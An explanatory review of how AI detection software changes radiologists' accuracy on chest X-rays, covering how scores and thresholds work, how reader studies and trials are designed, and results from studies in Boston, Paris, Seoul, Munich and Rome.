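# How radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI support

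## How does AI enter the reading of a chest X-ray, and how are its effects measured?

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of everything between the breastbone and the spine. A machine sends X-rays through the patient to a detector on the far side. Air in the lungs lets most of them pass and looks dark, while bone and fluid absorb more and look pale. Doctors use the picture to find pneumonia, fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion), air trapped between the lung and the chest wall (a pneumothorax), and nodules, which are small round spots that are sometimes early cancers. Chest X-rays account for around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Much of the interest in AI comes from a shortage of radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images. The same article puts the United Kingdom's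 shortfall at 30%, with some 330,000 X-rays waiting more than a month for a report.

A chest X-ray is cheap and quick to take but hard to read, because it shows the whole depth of the chest on one plane. Ribs cross blood vessels, the heart covers part of the left lung, and a vessel pointing at the detector appears as a round dot, much like a nodule. In earlier studies, readers missed roughly 18–32% of nodules, and *Oblique views of chest radiography from a designed rotation angle recommendation* attributes the misses largely to this overlap. Cancers are easiest to miss at the hila, where the vessels and airways enter the lungs, and at the apices, the tops of the lungs.

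After reading the X-ray, the radiologist produces a report that describes the findings and must also state what they mean for the patient. UK rules define reporting as a recorded evaluation that includes the outcome and its implications. For example, Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan (a cross-sectional X-ray scan) even if the chest X-ray is normal. Software that analyses only the image does part of this job.

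### From a score to a flag

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) includes the case of a 62-year-old man with a history of smoking who was short of breath. The original report on his X-ray recorded no abnormality. Three years and ten months later, a CT scan showed a mass in the lower right lung, which proved to be stage IV cancer. When the researchers ran commercial AI software over the old X-ray, it circled a suspected nodule in the same part of the lung.

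The software that draws that circle is a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which findings. This product's examples included more than 12,000 X-rays with nodules or masses, annotated by radiologists. For each new image, the network computes a score from 0 to 100 for every finding on its list, such as nodule or pleural effusion. If a score is above the alert threshold, which here was 15, the program displays a flag, a visible mark of a suspected finding. It shows nothing for scores below the threshold, so a radiologist cannot distinguish a nodule score of 14 from a score of zero.

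The flag then goes back to the hospital's image viewer. This product circles the suspicious area, prints the score of the main finding and lists any other findings above the threshold. Other products draw a box or a heat map. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, points out that in most installations the radiologist can see the result in the viewer but cannot correct it there.

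Reading the score as the chance of disease can mislead. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in Osaka whose developers trained it to give more conspicuous lesions higher scores, so its output partly measures how visible a lesion is. People choose the threshold. A public clinic in Singapore lowered its product's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, on a scale of 0 to 1, to miss less disease, though such a change also causes more false alarms.

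The software's errors also resemble those of radiologists. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues traced false flags to nipples, shoulder blades and vessels seen end-on. In *Performance of artificial intelligence-based software for the automatic detection of lung lesions*, a product missed 67 of 331 nodules, typically those that were smaller, fainter or behind other structures. Software that errs in the same places as the radiologist is less useful than its accuracy alone would suggest. The case of the 62-year-old man is also weak evidence of benefit, because the researchers knew which patients had developed cancer, whereas a radiologist at the time would have had to decide whether the flag marked a tumour or a nipple.

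### Five jobs for the same software

The same scores can serve quite different purposes, and the evidence for one does not carry over to another.

In concurrent reading, the AI's flags are available as soon as the radiologist opens the image. This is fast, but the radiologist may never form an opinion independent of the software. In a second-reader arrangement, the radiologist reads the X-ray unassisted, then sees the AI's output and may revise the reading. This preserves an independent opinion but requires another look at every image.

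Worklist prioritisation uses the scores to reorder the queue so that radiologists read flagged X-rays first. It is meant to shorten turnaround time, the time from taking the X-ray to the finished report, and it can do so even if the radiologist sees no AI marks on the image. In practice, hospitals combine this with other uses of AI. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) studied a Singapore clinic where X-rays that the software sorted as abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. For those it sorted as normal, the family doctor could look at the image and the AI's output and act at once, and the radiologist's report arrived by the next day.

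Report-drafting software goes further by writing the text itself. In the hospital workflow described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a junior doctor normally drafts the report and a senior one checks and signs it. With the AI, the image and a brief history go to a separate computer, and the radiologist has a draft to edit about three seconds later. Similar products are now arriving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Aidoc's First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). First Read was still investigational at the end of November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read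 AI* (2026).

Finally, software can clear normal X-rays and issue the reports without a radiologist. A product from Oxipit was the first to obtain European certification for this. UK law still requires a person to sign the report. Nash and colleagues raise the more basic problem that there is no agreed definition of "normal". An old scar or the expected traces of an operation might count as normal in one study and abnormal in another.

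### The measures, on 1,000 invented X-rays

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, and 50 of them show a nodule. The software flags 135.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No nodule | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a nodule that the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of X-rays without a nodule that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The alert rate is the share of all X-rays that it flags, here 135 of 1,000, or 13.5%. During the day, though, a radiologist experiences the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, which here is 40 of 135, or 30%. Seven in ten flags are false, even though the software is right on 90% of the X-rays without a nodule, because there are so many more X-rays without a nodule than with one.

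A lower threshold might catch 45 of the 50 nodules but raise the number of false alarms from 95 to 190. Sensitivity would then be 90%, specificity 80% and the positive predictive value 19%. The network itself would be no better or worse, so researchers usually measure its performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the chosen threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a nodule scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. The 50 X-rays with a nodule and the 950 without form 47,500 possible pairs, and if the X-ray with the nodule scores higher in 42,750 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC ignores where the threshold is set, it does not show how many false alarms a radiologist will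 face.

Researchers compute the same measures for people. Radiologists do not normally score their readings, so a study that needs an AUC asks them to rate their confidence, on a ten-point scale in the Osaka study. Results can then be reported for the software alone, for radiologists reading unassisted, and for radiologists reading with AI support. Only the difference between the last two measures the effect of that support. Even excellent software can fail to improve radiologists' readings if they ignore its correct flags or accept its wrong ones.

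A study's results also depend on whether it requires the right location, because a reader or program can call an X-ray abnormal while pointing at the wrong spot. In one of its two settings, the Osaka software alone identified 129 of the 139 X-rays with nodules or similar opacities. When Tomiyama and colleagues also required the correct zone of the lung, the figure fell to 113.

### Which X-rays, and who decides what they show

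Disease is rare in many settings, so a test on ordinary X-rays needs a great many of them to include enough abnormal cases. Researchers therefore enrich the test set with abnormal cases. In the Osaka study, 57% of patients had at least one abnormality. Enrichment need not distort sensitivity or specificity, but it inflates the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a regulatory handbook, describes a pneumothorax alert tool that the FDA cleared after a test on 619 X-rays, 139 of them positive. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 90.8%, so about three flags in four were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one flag in eleven would be correct in a hospital where one X-ray in a hundred shows a pneumothorax. Brady and colleagues therefore advise buyers to look at predictive values for their own patients before the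 AUC.

Enrichment can also change how readers behave. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for companies that test detection software, warns that readers who notice how common disease is in the test may read differently, which biases even sensitivity and specificity. Readers also know that their answers won't affect any patient's care.

These numbers all depend on knowing which X-rays are truly abnormal. The method used to decide this is called the reference standard, and none is perfect. A panel of experts looking at the same X-ray will miss any disease that isn't visible on it. CT shows far more, but researchers must then decide how to count lesions that appear on CT and not on the X-ray. If CT found 20 more nodules in the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, and the software had flagged none of them, counting them would lower its sensitivity from 40 in 50 (80%)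 to 40 in 70 (57%), with no change in the software. Tomiyama and colleagues labelled such cases negative. This is fair to readers, who cannot report what they cannot see, but the resulting sensitivity covers only visible disease, and a flag on a lesion that the human eye cannot see would count as a false alarm.

Relying on CT also restricts who can be in the study. Of 54,573 patients with chest X-rays at the Osaka hospital, only 3,901 were eligible, largely because the study required a CT within 14 days. Doctors do not order CT scans at random, so even the "normal" patients in such a study differ from typical chest X-ray patients. In Aidoc's preliminary study of its drafting tool, radiologists instead rated whether they agreed with reports, without knowing which ones had involved the AI. This method is practical on a large scale, but radiologists can agree with a report that is wrong.

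### What each kind of study can show

Most evidence on accuracy comes from reader studies, in which several radiologists read the same past cases with and without AI. These studies are usually small. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 review of such studies across radiology, found a median of six readers per study. In 73% of the studies it reviewed, the readers did not have the patients' clinical details.

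In the simplest design, called sequential, the radiologist reads an X-ray unassisted and records an answer, then sees the AI output and may change it. This closely matches the use of AI as a second reader, and the two answers come so close together that mood and fatigue hardly affect the comparison. But the assisted answer always comes second, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from that of looking again. If a reader finds 70 of 100 nodules at first and 80 on a second look with AI, the study attributes all ten extra nodules to the software, even if the reader would have found four of them by simply looking again. A reader who knows that help is coming may also commit to less the first time. One remedy in the FDA guidance is to withhold the AI output on a random fraction of cases and reveal which ones only after the first answer.

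*Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) used a randomised crossover design because of concern that reading order or recall may have biased earlier sequential studies. The study randomly divided 228 X-rays, half of them normal, into two groups of 114, and six readers interpreted every image both with and without the software. In a standard crossover, readers see group A unassisted and group B assisted in the first session, then the reverse in the second, so any advantage of a second look applies equally to both conditions. Accuracy still rose with the software, so a second look cannot explain the whole benefit. The study did not compare the two designs directly, so how much the sequential design had exaggerated the benefit remains unknown.

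Crossover studies need a washout period between sessions so that readers forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found washouts ranging from a few hours to two months, and cautions that readers may remember difficult cases for a long time, which are the cases where AI might help. Without a crossover, a washout reduces memory of the images but does not correct for practice. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, all three readers worked unassisted first and assisted a month later, so any practice gained in the first session would make the software look more helpful.

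Reader studies cannot show what happens to patients. The best way to measure that is a randomised trial in working hospitals, though such a trial measures only the effect of whatever the researchers randomised. The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, randomly assigned whole days at five English hospital trusts to AI prioritisation or the usual queue. Radiologists had the AI-marked images on both kinds of day, so the trial isolates the effect of queue order and cannot show whether the marks improved their reading.

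Many hospitals settle for comparing the months before the AI was installed with the months after. This comparison is weak because other things, such as staffing, the season or the mix of patients, can change over the same period. One of the Singapore doctors remarked that reports were coming back faster and hoped that the AI was the reason. A before-and-after study can measure how much faster the reports came back, but it can't establish whether the AI was responsible.

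Researchers can also study routine use through system logs or interviews. They can use logs to count discordance, the cases in which the AI's output and the radiologist's final report disagree, and to measure the workload that a threshold creates. In about ten weeks, the Singapore software sorted 410 of 587 X-rays as abnormal. In interviews, several doctors said they had concluded that the software called too many X-rays abnormal, and that they preferred to wait for the radiologist.

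## Does AI support make radiologists more accurate, and which of them gain?

In many reader studies, radiologists find more disease with AI support and raise few extra false alarms. Most of these studies used X-ray sets with far more disease than a hospital normally sees, and often half of the images were abnormal. There is less evidence from ordinary patients, and it is mixed. In a randomised trial at a health screening centre in Seoul, radiologists with AI found more than twice as many important lung nodules as those without it. In a 2026 study in Munich, four commercial products did not consistently make radiologists more accurate, and some radiologists reported more disease that wasn't there.

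### Gains in enriched test sets

In 2022, Ahn and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital tested software from the company Lunit on four findings: nodules, pneumonia, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. The six readers were two fully qualified radiologists, two fellows specialising in chest imaging and two residents, who are doctors still training in radiology (Morton, 2022, *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*). They read the same 497 X-rays with and without the AI, in what HospiMedica's *AI-Aided Interpretation of Chest X-Ray Improves Reader Performance and Efficiency* describes as a randomised crossover. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard.

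The readers' sensitivity rose for all four findings, while specificity held steady. The software's own sensitivity is in the last column.

| Finding | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 56.7% | 62.9% | 82.5% |
| Pneumonia | 67.3% | 71.9% | 88.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 88.9% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 79.2% | 96.5% | 100% |

All four gains were statistically significant, but the one for effusion, at 0.6 points, is too small to matter much. The readers also made much better use of the software for pneumothorax than for nodules. The software was about 21 points more sensitive than they were on pneumothorax, and they gained 17 points with its support. On nodules, it was about 26 points more sensitive, but they gained only 6. For about one nodule in five, the average reader must have not accepted a correct flag. A plausible reason is that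 a radiologist can usually check a pneumothorax flag by looking for the edge of the collapsed lung, whereas a faint dot stays ambiguous even after the software has flagged it.

Readings with AI support were slightly faster, averaging 36.9 seconds against 40.8 without it, but Hall (2022) reports in *Study Suggests AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation* that neither of the two fully qualified radiologists sped up. The researchers left out readings that took more than three minutes, which made up less than a tenth of the data. Those were probably the hard cases, so the results may not hold for the X-rays on which radiologists most want a second opinion.

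Bennani, Regnard and colleagues tested an AI product called ChestView at Cochin Hospital in Paris (*Using AI to improve radiologist performance in detecting abnormalities on chest radiographs*, 2023). They used X-rays from 500 patients who had also had a CT scan within 72 hours, and a senior chest radiologist marked the abnormalities with the CT as a guide. Four chest radiologists, four general radiologists and four residents each read half of the X-rays with AI and half without. AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience* reports that AI raised average sensitivity by 26 points for pneumothorax, 14 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia), 12 for nodules, 8.5 for effusion and 5.9 for masses in the centre of the chest. Specificity did not fall, and mean reading time dropped from 81 to 56 seconds.

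These effects are large against a demanding reference standard, but the conditions were artificial. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the readers had no time limit and no clinical history, half of the patients had a visible abnormality, and the average was 2.2 abnormalities per patient. The readers also had to look for only five kinds of abnormality, whereas in practice a radiologist has to consider anything an X-ray might show.

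Both of these studies compared separate readings. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2025), each reader instead recorded an unassisted answer and revised it immediately after seeing the AI's output. Nine radiologists and six doctors from other specialties read 300 X-rays from 40 US hospitals, 147 of them with nodules. Sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5%, while specificity barely changed, from 71.1% to 72.0%. The readers also located nodules better, improving from 0.73 to 0.81 on a variant of the AUC that gives credit only for marking the right spot.

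As in any sequential study, some of the gain may come from looking at each X-ray a second time rather than from the AI. The readers probably got better at telling nodules from their look-alikes. If they had only become more willing to call things nodules, they would also have raised more false alarms, and they did not.

### Results in ordinary patients

The best evidence that AI helps in actual practice comes from *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), a trial at Seoul National University Hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 10,476 people who had come for a health check to have their chest X-rays read with or without the AI's output. One of three radiologists, with 13 to 36 years of experience, read each X-ray. The researchers counted the "actionable" nodules that were reported on the X-ray and confirmed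 by a CT scan within three months. Actionable nodules were solid ones larger than 8 mm, or partly solid ones with a solid part larger than 6 mm.

The radiologists found such nodules in 31 of 5,238 people (0.59%) when they used AI and in 13 of 5,238 (0.25%) when they did not. That is about one extra nodule for every 290 people screened. The number of false referrals was the same in both groups, at 56.

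Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more disease, and the readers were experienced. But the trial took place at a single centre with three radiologists, who knew when they had AI support. Its evidence on cancer itself is also limited. The radiologists detected eight malignant nodules with AI and none without it, a statistically significant difference. However, AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening*, which covered Nam's 2022 conference presentation of the trial, reported 16 people with diagnosed lung cancer in the AI group and 8 in the other, and no significant difference in detection rates. With numbers this small, the result can depend on what counts as a detected cancer. Finding a cancer also does not prove that the patient lived longer.

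Lemke and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, got a much less favourable result. They used 1,861 X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, so the mix of cases matched what the hospital saw. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that five radiologists with one to six years of experience read each case five times, once unassisted and once with each of four commercial products, with a 14-day washout period between sessions. The radiologists looked for effusions, nodules, pneumothorax, masses in the centre of the chest, and infiltrates, the hazy areas that often mean pneumonia.

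None of the four products consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several radiologist-product pairings did worse than the same radiologist alone because false positives increased. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, cutting their median time by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. In some pairings, the radiologist also asked a senior colleague for help less often, which is a concern because the added confidence did not come with better accuracy.

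The washout period was half the minimum the FDA recommends. Readers who remembered cases would have tended to repeat their answers, which could hide some of the AI's effect. This was probably a small problem, since there were 1,200 patients to remember, and memory can't explain why false positives rose.

Two beginners in Rome showed an even sharper trade-off. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists with less than a year of experience read 500 consecutive X-rays from an outpatient clinic, first unassisted and then, three months later, with a version of the Lunit software. Sensitivity rose from 80.6% to 99.7% for one and from 82.9% to 99.0% for the other, while specificity fell from 93.2% to 87.8% and from 95.5% to 89.5%. The software alone had a specificity of only 63.9%, so the radiologists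 rejected most of its false flags. Giuliani and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that the radiologists had accepted some false flags without examining them critically.

The near-perfect sensitivity is misleading because the senior radiologist who set the reference standard used the same software. Whenever this expert accepted a flag, a beginner who also accepted it was counted as correct. The shared software also makes the loss of specificity more informative, because the beginners accepted flags that an expert had rejected after seeing the same AI output. Giuliani and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may instead have been too sceptical, but without CT scans they could not tell who was right.

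### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how common nodules are in each set of X-rays. Suppose that AI support raises a reader's sensitivity for nodules by 10 points and lowers specificity by 2. In a test set of 500 X-rays with nodules and 500 without, the reader finds 50 more nodules and raises 10 more false alarms, so the share of correct readings rises by 4 points. In a hospital with 50 nodules per 1,000 X-rays, the same reader finds 5 more nodules and raises 19 more false alarms, so the share falls by 1.4 points. This measure gives both kinds of error equal weight, but whether the change is worth having depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to order an unnecessary CT scan.

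The share of X-rays with findings differs widely between the studies. In the Boston set, 351 of 497 X-rays (71%) were abnormal. In the Seoul trial, 1.1% of X-rays showed an actionable nodule, according to *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting* (Morton, 2023).

The published numbers fit the FDA's warning that enrichment can change how people read. Without AI, the readers in the study by Robert and colleagues gave false alarms on 29% of the X-rays that had no nodule, while the radiologists in Seoul gave positive reports on 1.9% of all X-rays. The patients and the definition of a positive reading also differed, but no screening centre could send more than a quarter of its healthy visitors for a CT scan. A gain measured among readers who give so many false alarms might be larger or smaller when they return to their normal work. Enrichment can't fully explain the gains from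 AI, because the Seoul trial found a benefit at the natural rate of disease.

The products differ at least as much as the test sets. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a comparison of seven commercial systems for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%. Compared with the radiologists' reports, one system added 10 false positives and another more than 2,000. Plesner and colleagues had earlier tested four products on mostly elderly patients. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the software's positive results for pneumothorax were right 56–86% of the time, compared with 96% for radiologists. For airspace disease, a broad term for lungs filled with something other than air, the software's positive results were right only 40–50% of the time, which leaves readers with many false flags to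 reject.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how the accuracy of the AI's output affected radiologists' error. Radiologists estimated the probability of each finding on a scale from 0 to 100. Their error was the distance between that estimate and a reference probability, so a radiologist who put the chance at 30 when the reference was 80 had an error of 50. When the AI's own error was below 20 points, seeing its estimate reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by 16.8 points. Mistakes that large were very rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 readings in which the AI's error was below 20 points.

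However, a better product does not guarantee a better result. Readers using versions of the same Lunit software made clear gains in Boston and Seoul but lost specificity in Rome.

The choice of reference standard can bias the results in either direction. The Munich study used the final clinical reports to establish what each X-ray showed, along with CT scans for patients who had them. If the original radiologist had missed a faint nodule and the patient never had a CT, a reader who accepted the AI's correct flag would have counted as wrong. Some of the false positives in that study may be real disease. Requiring a CT scan for every patient, as in Paris, avoids this problem but narrows the range of patients.

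Companies also took part in several of the favourable studies. The ChestView paper by Bennani and colleagues has 16 authors, six of whom, including Bennani, gave an affiliation with Gleamer, which makes the software. People from AZmed, which makes a product called Rayvolve, helped write Bettinger, Lenczner and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm* (2024). In that study, nine readers raised their average AUC from 0.76 to 0.88 on 900 X-rays, measured against the consensus of three radiologists.

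A company involved in a study can choose the findings and X-rays on which its product does well, and it has little reason to publish disappointing results. Its involvement does not make a result wrong, however, and the Paris study had a stricter reference standard than most. The Munich researchers tested four products side by side on consecutive patients, which left less room for favourable choices. Studies with company involvement also tend to use enriched test sets, so we can't tell from these few studies how much each affects the results.

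Experience also seems an obvious explanation. The readers in Munich and Rome were early in their careers, while those in Seoul had decades of experience and may have been better at dismissing the AI's false flags. If so, AI would help experts most, the opposite of what many researchers have concluded.

### Do beginners gain more?

Beginners are usually expected to gain the most from AI because they miss the most, and several studies seem to support this. In Paris, general radiologists and residents with AI performed as well as chest radiologists without it. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* compared 18 readers in six groups, from radiologists down to junior radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays. All six groups improved with AI, and the five below the top one did not differ significantly from each other afterwards. But the groups averaged only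 three readers each, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

Two of the study's X-rays show how the software helped less trained readers and where its help was limited. In one, taken with the patient lying down, the pneumothorax appeared as an unusually deep angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. Only the fully qualified radiologists were sure of it without AI, but every group was sure with AI. In the other, a fold of skin looked like the edge of a collapsed lung, and some junior radiographers still reported a pneumothorax with AI support.

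Doctors outside radiology also benefit. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, they were as accurate as radiologists when both groups had AI. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that Gaube and colleagues found a significant improvement among internal medicine and emergency doctors who saw AI annotations. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024), who include staff of the manufacturer Siemens, reached a similar conclusion for emergency X-rays in *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*. In a small study of AI-assisted structured reports, described in EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, novices gained more than readers with some training.

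The Paris comparison of beginners using AI with experts working without it shows that AI can raise beginners to a certain level, but not that they gain more than experts, who would also improve with AI. *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* gives the accuracy of four groups with and without AI.

| Readers | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
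| Less experienced non-radiologists | 68.1% | 76.6% | 8.5 |
| More experienced non-radiologists | 75.7% | 83.6% | 7.9 |
| Less experienced radiologists | 68.8% | 77.3% | 8.5 |
| More experienced radiologists | 80.7% | 88.6% | 7.9 |

In the researchers' figures, radiologists and non-radiologists gained almost equally from AI support. The difference between the lowest and highest groups shrank only from 12.6 points to 12.0, although the researchers concluded that AI can narrow the gap between radiologists and non-radiologists.

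*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a contest among 111 radiologists in which the gain from AI did not rise or fall steadily with seniority either. Average scores rose from 593 to 613 among junior doctors, from 597 to 622 among those in mid-career and from 599 to 616 among seniors. All of them read 50 X-rays without AI and then a different 50 with it, so the second set may have been easier. That would inflate the gains but would not obviously favour one level of seniority over another.

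### Large differences that experience does not predict

Most of these studies had only a handful of readers at each level, so one unusually good or bad resident can change a group's average. Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists from an experiment with 227. The radiologists assessed 15 findings on X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Of the 140, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 others without it, and the remaining 33 read the same 60 cases under both conditions. The AI gave only probabilities, with no box or heat map to show where the suspected abnormality was.

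The effect of AI support varied widely between radiologists. Across all findings combined, error fell by 1.4 points on the 100-point scale for the radiologist who benefited most and rose by 1.3 for the one who fared worst. Without AI, radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. In judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, one radiologist improved by 5.6 points with AI, while another worsened by 8.9.

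Some of this spread is luck, since 30 cases per condition is not many. Yu and colleagues therefore pulled each radiologist's estimated effect towards the average, a standard correction for noisy measurements, then split the radiologists into an upper and a lower half. The upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. A perfect predictor of who benefits from AI would separate the halves by the same 0.83 points, so the gap is a benchmark for predictors. It isn't a finding in itself, because sorting people by their results always produces a difference.

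Radiologists' experience did not predict who would gain more from AI support. For the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, the researchers built a prediction from three facts: whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. The half predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half improved by 0.09. None of the three facts predicted the benefit better alone, and the same was true when the researchers measured the effect with the AUC.

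These figures also put the average effect on error close to zero. Yet sensitivity rose by 1.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radiologist, while the change in specificity ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. Average error can barely change while sensitivity rises because most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays, so slightly higher estimates on many healthy images can cancel out better estimates on the few diseased ones. The same readings would have looked like a clear success if only sensitivity had been reported.

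Experience matters so little because years of practice don't show whether a radiologist's mistakes are ones the software can catch. Without AI, the two beginners in Rome had almost the same overall sensitivity, but one found 68.5% of consolidations and the other 92.9%. For calcifications, which are hard deposits of calcium, the first found 93.8% and the second 25%. With AI, the first gained 29 percentage points on consolidations and nothing on calcifications, while the second gained 4 points on consolidations and 37 on calcifications. Experience also doesn't necessarily show how well a radiologist can tell the software's correct flags from its wrong ones, which the Munich readers sometimes failed to do.

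### How weak readers can appear to gain

In a simple analysis, how well radiologists read without AI predicts who gains from it better than years of practice does, as one would expect. Those who do badly without AI tend to improve with it, while those who do well tend to improve less or get worse. However, much of this pattern can come from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

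Radiologists who score low without AI can appear to gain from it, and those who score high can appear to lose, even if the software has no effect. Suppose a group of equally skilled radiologists, who each find 70% of nodules in the long run, each read 50 X-rays with a nodule. By chance, some find only 30 and others find 40. When they read the X-rays again with the software, both groups find about 35 on average, because their first scores differed only by chance. The low scorers appear to have gained 10 percentage points from the AI, and the high scorers appear to have lost 10. A researcher who plotted the gains against the first scores would see a clear slope and might wrongly conclude that weak readers should get the software first.

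To avoid this mistake, researchers can judge each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and measure the effect of AI on another, so that bad luck on the first set doesn't affect the measured benefit. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both purposes, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to add about a third of a point of benefit, and the relationship was highly significant. When they used separate cases, most of this relationship disappeared, and they could not distinguish what remained from zero. Skill may still matter, since the estimate leaned towards a greater benefit for weaker readers. For three individual findings it was significant until the researchers corrected for having tested 15.

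Weaker readers remained weaker with AI support. Radiologists who had smaller errors without AI on one set of cases also had smaller errors with AI on a different set, for all findings together and for 12 of the 15 individual findings.

Regression to the mean does not explain every report that beginners gain more. It arises when researchers identify weak readers by the same scores they later use to measure improvement. Residents and emergency doctors are grouped by role rather than by score, so their gains need another explanation, such as small samples or a real benefit. Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, so their results can't settle the question for people outside radiology. AI quite possibly helps a family doctor more than a radiologist, even though experience predicts little among radiologists. The LuAna trial, described in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited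 Settings*, will test whether AI support improves general practitioners' reading of chest X-rays in clinical use, using a consensus of expert radiologists as the reference standard.

Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure each radiologist's response to the software, on X-rays like those of their own patients, before deciding who should use it. That would be more reliable than going by seniority, but the test would have to be long. With only 30 cases read with AI and 30 without, a good or bad day could easily be mistaken for a good or bad response to the software.

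## How do radiologists combine the AI's estimate with their own?

An AI estimate helps only if the radiologist moves towards it by the right amount. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how far radiologists move in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they shifted their estimates towards it, but on average they became no more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it came from the same image they had just read. These results are from the November 2025 revision of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues have also reanalysed the experiment's data.

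### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read images for hospitals remotely, and 33 worked for VinMec, a healthcare provider in Vietnam. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of 14 findings.

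Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers could see from the slider how far the AI had moved a radiologist's opinion, even when the recommendation stayed the same.

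The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness that another avoids.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions | Nobody reads the same X-ray with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart | Readers may remember a case |
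| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look may help even without AI |

In the second design, radiologists moved towards the AI's estimate when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Remembering the estimate therefore does not seem to have biased their later readings.

Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years of experience, set the reference standard. They read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave it averaged above 50%. Error was measured as in the reanalysis by Yu and colleagues, except that the reference was this yes-or-no verdict, scored as 100% or 0%, instead of a probability.

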